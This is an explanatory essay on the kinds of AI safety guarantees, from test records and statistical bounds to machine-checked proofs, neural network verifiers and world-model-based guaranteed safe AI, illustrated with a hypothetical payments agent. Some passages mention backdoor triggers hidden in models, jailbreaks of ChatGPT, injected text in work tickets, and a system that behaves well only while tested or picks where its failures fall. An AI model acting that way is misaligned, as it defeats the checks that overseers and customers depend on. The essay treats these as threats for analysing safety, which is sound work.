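# What different kinds of AI safety guarantee promise

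## The parts of a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated system has a stated safety property under stated assumptions, supported by an argument or evidence. Engineers have given such guarantees for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, now propose them for AI, and they use the word "guarantee" for claims that have little in common. Some offer a mathematical proof about a program, some offer a failure rate calculated from tests, and others offer a theorem that a training method would arrive at safe behaviour given enough data and time.

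*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, which means proving a property from an exact description of a system, as a 100% guarantee if the stated assumptions hold. It also says that the methods of mid-2025 could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as separate types. It treats testing as crucial for safety but does not count it as a formal guarantee.

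### Five claims about a payments agent

A payments company might use an AI agent to work on its software. The agent receives a written task, edits the code and submits the edit, called a change, for merging into the live system. It must never expose customer records, such as names, card numbers and transaction histories.

Companies already use agents of this kind. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week in which agents wrote all the code and a human reviewed it, according to the engineer Alistair Gray in Stripe's *Minions*. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) gives the same figure. Stripe runs the agents in a test environment where they cannot reach real user data or production services, and it has more than three million automated tests. But once the agents' code is merged, it runs where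 the user data is. A change that copies card numbers into an error log can expose them long after the agent has finished its task.

The engineers at the imagined company could make at least five different claims:

- Test record: "We gave the agent 3,000 test tasks, and none of its changes exposed a customer record."
- Statistical bound: "With 95% confidence, the agent exposes a record in at most 0.1% of its changes, on tasks from the same source as our tests."
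- Filter proof: "The filter in front of the customer database releases a record only to a caller with permission to see it, whatever the request."
- Deployment bound: "If we deploy this one change, the probability that it exposes a record within 30 days is at most one in a million, according to our mathematical model of the payments system and its users."
- Convergence claim: "Given enough data, training time and model capacity, our training method produces an agent that answers honestly, including when we ask whether a change exposes records."

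Each claim has the same five parts, and the claims differ in nearly all of them.

| Claim | Object | Property | Quantifier | Resources assumed | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test record | The trained agent | No exposure that the tests can detect | The 3,000 tasks tried | 3,000 test runs | The tests recognise an exposure |
| Statistical bound | The trained agent | No exposure that the tests can detect | All but a small share of tasks | 3,000 test runs | Test tasks are independent, and later tasks come from the same distribution |
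| Filter proof | The filter's code | Only permitted callers receive records | Every request | A finished proof and the time to check it | The permissions are correct, nothing bypasses the filter, and the hardware works |
| Deployment bound | One change | No exposure within 30 days | All but a one-in-a-million chance | Enough computation to work out the bound | The model does not understate the risks |
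| Convergence claim | A training game | Honest answers | The long run | Data, time and capacity without a stated limit | Training settles where the theorem places it |

The object of a guarantee is easy to overlook. The filter proof is about ordinary code, and it would remain true if the agent were malicious. That can be an advantage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with guarantees that rest on a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The paper points out that a proof may cover an AI system's output instead of the system, and that it then holds even if nobody can interpret the system. The drawback is that every output needs its own proof, which at Stripe's volume would mean 1,300 proofs a week.

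The convergence claim is less directly about the agent on the company's servers. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process meets its specification if it has enough resources. In the team's May 2025 research agenda, these are theorems about the equilibria of training games, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies such that no player gains by changing only their own. The team notes that it still needs a reason to believe that training a real model ends at an equilibrium, so the theorem alone does not yet give a company a guarantee about any particular agent.

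A specification is a precise statement of the property to be guaranteed, and it can omit much of what was meant. For example, "never expose customer records" might become "no field marked as customer data reaches a recipient who is not on the access list". This version is precise enough to prove things about, but it doesn't cover fields that someone forgot to mark, or totals so narrow that they describe a single customer. Honesty is a much broader property. UK AISI chose it partly because people can ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, so this one property is useful against many dangers. The agenda describes honesty as relatively easy to be precise about, but it also lists a formal definition as an open problem, because the debate methods the team studies aim at correct answers and an honest system can be wrong.

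Resources and other assumptions deserve separate columns because they fail differently. A company can measure a shortage of computing power and perhaps buy more, but a false assumption may go unnoticed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by interfering with the physical hardware, which the proofs had assumed would work correctly. They also argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a fair defence of formal models, though stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

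### Worst case, average case, ε and δ

A guarantee's quantifier specifies which cases it covers. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, so a single counterexample refutes it. An average-case guarantee is a claim about the share of failures on inputs from a stated distribution, so it can be true even if many of those inputs cause failures.

An average-case claim based on samples needs two numbers. The first, the error tolerance ε (epsilon), is the highest failure rate that the bound allows. The second, δ (delta), is the chance that the bound is wrong because the sample was unlucky, and 1−δ is the confidence. In the statistical bound on the payments agent, ε is 0.1% and δ is 5%. An agent that exposed records in exactly 0.1% of its changes would have just under a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure.

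People often state ε without δ. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" is correct, but the confidence is only 63%, because a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Raising the confidence to 95% takes about three million miles without a failure.

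Whether a given ε is small depends on how often the system acts. At 1,300 changes a week, a tolerance of 0.1% permits 1.3 exposures a week, or nearly 70 a year. Navaie (2026) argues more generally in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research would treat a 99.9% success rate as excellent, but safety research has to account for the other 0.1% because a failure there may be irreversible.

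The convergence claim is about the long run. If UK AISI can remove a known obstacle in debate training, it expects its asymptotic guarantees to provide a success rate of 1−ε, meaning that the share of wrong answers falls to ε with enough training. A theorem of this form need not specify how much training is enough.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce content that OpenAI's rules disallowed. The object of this claim is a trained model and the quantifier is a share of cases, but the share is relative to GPT-3.5's failure rate. GPT-4 would have failed on 1.8% of prompts if GPT-3.5 failed on 10%, and on 9% if GPT-3.5 failed on 50%. Agarwal (2026) includes the figure in a table of safety claims in *No Certificate for Alignment* and accepts it as accurate for the internal set of hostile prompts on which OpenAI measured it, but the figure puts no bound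 on behaviour outside that set.

### Sound and complete

A guarantee often comes from a checking procedure, in which a program or a person following a method accepts some things and rejects others. The procedure is sound if it never accepts anything false or unsafe, and complete if it never rejects anything true or safe.

Suppose the payments company installs a checker that blocks every change to code that customer data could reach. If the checker identifies that code correctly, it is sound, because no change that exposes records gets through. But it is far from complete, because it also blocks many harmless changes. In a week with 1,300 changes, of which 200 touch such code and two would expose a record, it blocks those two and 198 harmless ones. A checker that accepts every change is complete but useless for safety. A safety guarantee needs soundness, but an incomplete checker wastes time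 and money, and a company will switch it off if it wastes enough.

Agarwal adds another property, tractability, which means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. She asks anyone making a safety claim to state which of soundness, completeness and tractability the claim gives up, and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover.

The same vocabulary applies to models of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 proposal from among its own authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is inexact, but a safety proof can rely on it if it is always true. Similarly, the deployment bound on the payments agent requires a model that never rules out something an employee might do, but the model need not predict what each employee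 will do with a log file.

### A ranking from level 0 to level 10

Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" to mean whatever produces the quantitative assurance. They rank verifiers by the strength of the resulting guarantee, on eleven levels that fall into a few groups.

| Levels | What the verifier does | What people know after a finite run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative guarantee | Nothing measurable |
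| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised (1), standardised (2), or generated at random from a template (3) | How the system did on those tests |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, from the system's outputs alone (4) or also from its internal states (5) | Which failures the search found |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would reach every possible input if it ran forever (6), starting where failures seem likeliest (7) | An estimate that more computing improves |
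| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered at any moment | How much remains unchecked |
| 9–10 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure (9), briefly enough for a human to read and check (10) | A limit that the true probability does not exceed |

The paper counts only levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. The definitions of the levels explain why, since from level 8 upwards people can stop the verifier after a finite time and know how much doubt is left.

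Testing doesn't measure that doubt, because testers may miss a serious failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also cite work showing that someone can hide a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. Automated search at levels 4 and 5 is more thorough, but finding nothing still doesn't prove that no failure exists.

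Levels 6 and 7 come with a theorem that the search will eventually find the failures it has missed, but they still fall below the line. At any given moment the search may have missed a whole region of failures, so its estimate could be badly wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that nobody can take such an estimate at face value, and claims only that it becomes more trustworthy as computing power grows. For the payments agent, a search might have run for a month and found no exposure because it had not yet tried a refund in a currency without decimal places.

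Level 8 is the weakest of the strong levels. Knowing that 2% of the possible states remain unchecked is useful, but the failure may lie in that 2%. A level 9 verifier bounds the probability of failure relative to the world model, and the bound can be zero when the verifier finds a full proof. Level 10 matters less than its position suggests. The paper notes that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people can trust a long proof they have never read if they understand the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

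On this ranking, the payments company's test record belongs at level 1 or 2, and the filter proof and deployment bound belong at level 9 if the reasoning behind them is sound. The other two claims fit the ranking badly. The statistical bound gives a definite number after a finite effort, as the strong levels do, but it comes from ordinary testing and has a 5% chance of being wrong. The convergence claim resembles levels 6 and 7 because it holds in the limit. But those levels involve a search that converges through the behaviour of an existing system, whereas the convergence claim is about the training that would produce a system.

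### Why one ladder is not enough

The ranking of verifiers measures how firmly a result is established, not how much it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues address coverage with two more rankings, one of world models from 0 to 5 and one of specifications from 0 to 7. A level 3 specification consists of hand-written rules for limited properties, while a level 7 specification is a complete account of everything humans might want, in all contexts. A level 9 proof of a level 3 specification therefore firmly establishes only those limited properties.

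The filter proof is such a result. It covers every request, including hostile ones, and anyone can check it today. The convergence claim is weaker in both respects, because it allows a share of failures and sets no limit on the resources it needs. But it concerns a far broader property, honesty. An honest agent would disclose a leak through the filter, a leak through an error log, or a plan to sell the database, if it knew about them and someone asked.

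A simple way to compare two guarantees is to ask whether either implies the other. Even if the filter proof is true, the agent may still lie about a change that copies records by some other route, and today's filter may have many flaws even if the convergence claim, which concerns the limit, is true. Neither guarantee implies the other, so we can say which is stronger only in a given part, not overall. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related argument that solving narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions does not establish general guarantees.

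Computer security faced this problem decades ago. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard in use since 1999, evaluators grade products from EAL1 to EAL7. When Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4, people discussed what the grade meant. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, endorsed a correspondent's explanation that the grade specifies assurance, meaning which processes the evaluators followed and how rigorously, while a separate document called a protection profile specifies what the product has to do. The top grade has gone mostly to products with one narrow function, because people can analyse those formally. A one-way data link can therefore have a higher grade than an operating system without meeting the security requirements for an operating system.

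*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies, from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The levels grade how much confidence to place in an auditor's findings, but a well-established finding may still be weak evidence of safety. For example, an audit at the highest level could establish with great confidence that a company's safety evidence consists of 3,000 passed tests.

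### Three tests for any guarantee

No single scale can rank the guarantees, so it is more useful to check whether each one holds with finite computing power, under distribution shift, and under adversarial pressure.

The test of finite computing power applies to the developers who train the system, to whoever runs the check, and to the system itself, which has limited computing power for each answer. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their description of guaranteed safe AI, which they say should take bounded computational resources into account. The filter proof passes the test once the proof exists and a computer has checked it. The convergence claim fails the test until someone supplies a rate, meaning how much training it takes to bring the error down to a given ε.

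Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The autonomous vehicle's million clean miles become weaker evidence of safety if human drivers get used to such vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them, an example Dalrymple and colleagues take from traffic research. They advise assuming that shift will happen, because powerful AI tends to create new situations through its own actions. The payments agent would do this every week, since each merged change alters the code it works on next. After a year, the 3,000 test tasks describe software that no longer exists. Shift can also affect proofs to the extent that they cover a limited set of inputs. Agarwal observes that ensuring this set matches real use is harder than the verification itself.

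Adversarial pressure means inputs or outputs chosen to cause failure, either by an outsider or by the system itself. Stripe's agents read internal documents and the details of work tickets, so anyone who can write a ticket for a similar agent can add text to its input. A random sample of past tickets would contain few or no attacks, and an attacker may be better than the testers at finding inputs that cause failure. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Navaie even says that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception.

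UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats the failures allowed by a tolerance of ε as random, whereas in the worst case for safety an advanced model controls where they occur. If the payments agent fails at random in one change out of a thousand, the usual result might be a card number in an internal log, but if it can choose which change fails, it can publish the whole database. A worst-case guarantee such as the filter proof removes that choice within the set it covers, so an adversary has to attack the assumptions instead, for instance by writing a change that reads the database without going through the filter.

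## Proofs about programs and neural networks

A machine-checked proof is a proof written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of logical rules. The payments company's filter is small enough to show how this works for software.

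### Proving the filter correct

A simplified filter takes a list of customer records and returns the ones that a caller may see:

```
release(records, caller):
    out = empty list
    for each record r in records:
        if permitted(caller, r):
            add r to out
    return out
```

The specification is that, for every list of records and every caller, the returned list contains only records for which `permitted(caller, r)` is true. Tests can try some lists, but there is no limit to how many lists there are. A proof covers them all with a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is "the caller may see every record in `out`", and the argument goes as follows:

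- Before the first pass, `out` is empty, so the invariant is true.
- If the invariant is true at the start of a pass, it is still true at the end, because the pass either leaves `out` alone or adds a record that has just passed the check.
- When the loop ends, the function returns `out`, so the invariant gives the specification.

This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it works as well for ten million records as for three.

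Suppose the payments agent changes the condition to `if permitted(caller, r) or debug_mode`. The middle step fails, because a pass in debug mode can add a record the caller is not permitted to see. The checker rejects the old proof, and nobody can write a new one because the program no longer meets the specification.

A function that always returns an empty list would also satisfy this specification. If the company wants callers to receive every record they are permitted to see, the specification needs a second clause and the proof needs a stronger invariant, that `out` holds exactly the permitted records among those the loop has reached so far. The proof also assumes that `permitted` doesn't change while the loop runs. If a manager revokes a caller's access during that time, the function can return a record the caller is no longer allowed to see, even though the theorem is still true.

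Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the reasoning. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that programmers often still have to supply invariants and other annotations, which requires a knowledge of logic that most of them lack. It also reports that the handwritten, machine-checked correctness proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

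### Trusting the checker but not the author

An AI system can do this work without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The payments company could therefore let the agent that wrote the filter also write the proof, even if the agent might be malicious, as long as humans control the specification and the checker.

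Checkers do have flaws. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Trail of Bits (2026) exploited one in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, to obtain a very short "proof" of a theorem whose real proof fills more than a hundred pages. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the result would have seen a fourth axiom besides the three standard ones. It came from a shortcut that lets compiled code settle a step, so the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its small core. Trail of Bits recommends routinely checking which axioms a proof uses and doing more work on independent checkers, since one bug is unlikely to affect two separately written programs.

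A proof checker accepts axioms without proof, so they matter even when the checker works perfectly. The Ethereum Foundation describes proofs in Lean about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs use four explicit axioms, one of which states that SP1's memory protection is disabled. If two axioms contradict each other, anything follows from them, including that an unsafe program is safe.

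As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk moves to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had the model Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit formally, mostly in Lean, and got 16 code changes that fixed bugs. They call this an excellent way of finding bugs, but note that a checked proof covers only its own formal model of the code and its own specification. If the same AI writes the formal description of the code, the specification and the proof, the checker only tests whether the AI's work is consistent with itself, so it can miss an error in the description. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field and thinks that AI has made it mainstream within a year, but he doesn't find the words "formally verified" reassuring on their own, because people use them for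 very different things.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

The largest demonstration so far took its specifications from existing tests instead of having people write new ones. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random and altered inputs to see whether any crash it. Each test has a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to the library. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, had Claude try to prove that no input could crash these harnesses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 libraries.

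EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of the 239 harnesses in the 123 libraries, that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. This rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions on those inputs. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only try a tiny fraction of them. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks.

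The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than their source code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof about a Linux program compiled for x86, which Leip believes is the first of its kind.

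Trying to prove a false property tends to reveal an input for which it fails. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired versions, and a company that still runs the old version of such a library has no guarantee.

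The standard point of comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and the proof of the CompCert compiler took about three person-years. Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines by OpenNET's count. A program of 18,000 instructions has roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years.

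That figure makes Claude's work look more impressive than it is, because lines of proof are a poor measure of work and a machine's proofs may be longer than they need to be. The seL4 proof also establishes much more, namely that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. The achievement is making it practical to produce hundreds of proofs of a modest property for software that people already use.

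Some of the results prove more than the absence of crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, notes that many harnesses also test a higher-level property. For example, a harness may compress some data, decompress it, and fail if the result differs from the original. The paper points out that proving this harness never fails also proves that compression loses nothing. OpenNET adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard.

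Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. Nobody can prove that the description matches real Python, because real Python has no other exact definition, so that match had to be tested instead. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining 850 or so disagreements turned out to be known edge cases.

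The main limitation is that a harness fixes how the library is used. *Pre-QED* explains that the proof covers exactly the calls the harness makes, not other programs' uses of the library. Suppose a harness always gives a decompression function enough memory for its output. If the payments agent writes a change that calls the same function with too little memory, the function may overwrite other data even though every theorem is still true. For this reason, *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzzing harnesses are a good basis for verification.

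Relying on a machine-checked proof also means trusting the harness, the exact wording of the theorem, the Rocq checker, the compiler that built Rocq, and the operating system and hardware that Rocq runs on. OpenNET lists several sources of failure that the proofs leave out: programs that do several things at once, programs that load other code while running (a typical payments service routinely does both), and hardware faults.

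### Interval bounds on a small neural network

None of these proofs is about an AI model. A neural network is also a program, and a simple one. It mostly multiplies numbers, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the result, repeatedly. But writing invariants depends on knowing what a program's variables are for. A programmer can usually explain this for an ordinary program, whereas the values inside a trained network have no such labels, so verifiers start from the arithmetic.

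A common function in neural networks is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose the payments company uses a tiny network to decide which changes need a human reviewer. It takes one number x, computed from the change, and produces a score:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

If y exceeds 1.5, the change goes live without review. The company wants a proof that every change with x between −1 and 1 gets a review, so it needs to show that y never exceeds 1.5 on that range.

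The property is true. When x is negative, the second term is zero and y equals x + 1, which is less than 1. When x is zero or positive, y equals (x + 1) − x, which is exactly 1. So y always lies between 0 and 1.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way for a computer to look for such a proof. It replaces each number with a range and works forward through the network. With x between −1 and 1, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The score is the first minus the second, so the method places it between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the property, even though it is true.

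The bound is loose because the method has forgotten that both neurons receive the same x. A score of 2 would require x = 1 for the first neuron and x ≤ 0 for the second. One remedy is to cut the range into pieces and bound each of them:

| Range of x | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
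| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The last three rows together cover the whole range and prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Proving a tighter bound takes more pieces. Where the input is positive, a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w, so that part of the range must be cut into ten pieces to prove that y is at most 1.1. No finite number of pieces proves that y is at most 1, although this is true. The number of boxes to check also multiplies with each added input, so a network with ten inputs, each cut into ten pieces, has ten billion boxes.

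Interval bound propagation is a sound but incomplete verification method. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) divides verifiers into complete and incomplete methods. Complete methods determine whether a property is true or false, and can often produce a counterexample when it is false, but they scale badly, while incomplete methods can handle larger networks.

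### What current verifiers can prove

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025. The two-neuron network is enough to show what α and β do.

CROWN bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves the connection to x. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first neuron is exactly x + 1. The second neuron has a bend at zero, but ReLU(x) is always at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. It follows that

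y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x

On the range from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the same useless bound of 2 as before, but a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. The verifier searches for good slopes across all neurons at once.

On larger networks, even the best slopes may leave a gap. The verifier then splits a neuron into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it isn't, and the β terms bring each case's condition into the bound. When the second neuron is off, x ≤ 0 and y = x + 1. Without the condition x ≤ 0, y could be as high as 2, at x = 1. With it, −βx is at least zero for any β ≥ 0, so adding this term to the right-hand side gives a valid bound, y ≤ (x + 1) − βx. Setting β = 1 again gives y ≤ 1.

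Once the verifier has split every neuron, the network is linear in each case and the answer is exact. But fifty undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, and because the problem is NP-hard, probably no method avoids such growth on every network.

The properties that verifiers prove are usually narrow. In an early success, *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) studied networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 hidden neurons. It proved that most of these networks, within stated ranges of distance and speed, never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. More often the property is local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives a particular image the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. Local robustness has to be proved separately for each image.

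According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the networks in VNN-COMP have a few hundred to a few million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. A model with 300 billion parameters is 100,000 times as large as a network with three million, and the computation needed for verification can grow much faster than the size. Even simple analyses take from a few seconds to days.

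Besides size, a network's architecture can make verification difficult. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that most research covers feed-forward networks built from functions like ReLU, and that few publications cover transformers, the design behind language models. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that loose bounds are good enough, but this tends to make the network much less accurate on ordinary inputs. Someone would also still have to write the specification. "The label stays the same when the pixels change slightly" is easy to formalise, but there is no comparable formula for a code change that doesn't expose customer records.

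Bounding what a language model does on one given prompt is more practical. BEAVER, which Suresh and colleagues introduced in 2025, explores the texts that the model might produce and adds up their probabilities. It handles rules such as "contains no personal data", where later text can't undo a violation, so it can stop extending a text at the first violation. If the search has found safe texts with a total probability of 97% and violations with 1%, the probability of a violation lies between 1% and 3%, whatever is in the remaining 2%. The method runs the model instead of reasoning about its parameters, so it can work on real language models. But the payments agent receives a different prompt for every task, and a bound for one prompt doesn't apply to others.

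### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether such an understanding could shorten a proof of a network's performance. They tried this on 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

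The statement to prove was a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this model is right on at least 90% of all lists". This is an average-case guarantee, but it is proved rather than estimated from a sample, so δ is zero. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list, which gives its exact accuracy. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but more than a billion billion lists of ten.

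A shorter proof uses the way the model works. These transformers attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to most. A verifier can check attention and copying separately by measuring how much more the model attends to one number than another and how reliably it copies each number. This requires checking combinations of two or three numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only about 262,000 (64³) combinations of three. The verifier assumes the worst case for any interaction between the parts that it hasn't examined. It counts a list as correct only if the model would get it right even in that case, so the bound is always true but usually below the real accuracy.

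Shorter proofs therefore tend to give looser bounds. An exhaustive check is exact but very long, while the statement that accuracy is at least 0% needs no proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. A compact proof is therefore a test of an explanation as well as a guarantee. If someone claims to understand a network but can't use that understanding to shorten a proof, their explanation may be incomplete.

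The main obstacle was what they called compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes a network only approximately, and what it leaves out looks like noise. Suppose 100 small errors, each of size 0.01, affect an output. If they are as random as they look, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.1. But checking that they cancel makes the proof long again, and without that check the proof has to allow for a sum of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Interval bound propagation had the same difficulty with two neurons, and a deep network adds new errors at every layer.

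Later work extended the method to other small models. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, an operation that generalises addition. Their explanation of the networks produced proofs about three times as fast as an exhaustive check, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Researchers had found earlier explanations of the same networks convincing, but those explanations gave no useful bound on accuracy. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked on the ReLU layer of transformers that add numbers the way hours are added on a clock, because such layers had been the main obstacle to shorter proofs. Accuracy is easy to specify for all these networks because each performs a single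 mathematical task with an exact right answer, but most things people want from a language model are not easy to specify.

### Proofs under the three tests

Limited computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to proofs about ordinary software, but it still prevents anyone from proving interesting properties of neural networks as large as the ones companies deploy.

A proof for every input under 64 MB doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so a change in what users send cannot weaken it. But the filter proof has to be redone, or at least rechecked, whenever someone edits the filter, and proofs about a neural network don't carry over to the new version after further training. A company that merges 1,300 changes a week therefore has reason to keep the proved part small and to stop agents from editing it casually.

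Proofs do best against an adversary, as long as the adversary stays within the inputs that the theorem covers. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and Keel is a checker, proved correct, for certificates that these programs are safe. *Keel* (2026) compares it with an existing checker that has no such proof, using a fuzzer that sent both about 64 million corrupted certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The other checker had several bugs, and a 180-byte certificate was enough to make it read from an invalid address, which is a serious fault inside the kernel. Keel's theorem covers every certificate, including any designed by an attacker more skilled than a fuzzer.

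A proof gives no protection outside that set. An attacker can send a 65 MB file, call a library function in a way that no harness does, or exploit two operations that run at the same time. Proofs designed for AI agents have the same limit. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software framework around an agent emits only permitted actions whatever the model outputs, but it assumes that all the agent's effects pass through that framework. Unlike most outsiders, the payments agent can also change the code around the filter, because that is its job. If one of its changes makes `permitted` return true for everyone, the filter will release the whole database even though the theorem about the filter is still true.

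## Proofs about what a system does in the world

The filter proof covers what one program returns, but the harm to a customer comes later, when an employee opens a log file full of card numbers or a supplier's system copies it. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes. Proving anything about outcomes requires a mathematical description of how outputs lead to outcomes in the world, and their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, is largely a plan for building and using such descriptions.

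### World model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier shows how far the system, or a single output, meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much.

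For the payments agent, the model might include the code, the log files, the backups and the employees who can open them. It can also include every action that each employee's permissions allow, and the verifier then has to check that the specification holds for all of them. If someone who can read the logs can also email a stranger, a change passes only if it never writes a card number to a log. The company will therefore reject some harmless changes.

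The guarantee can take three forms. For one change over 30 days, they are:

- Proof: "The change exposes no record in any course of events that the model allows."
- Sound probability bound: "Under the model, the probability of an exposure is at most one in a million."
- Asymptotic estimate: "Our current estimate of the upper bound is one in a million, and the estimate converges on a correct one as we spend more computing power."

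The third is a fallback for when nobody can find a proof or define the unwanted behaviour exactly. Like levels 6 and 7 in the ranking of verifiers, it may be badly wrong at any given moment.

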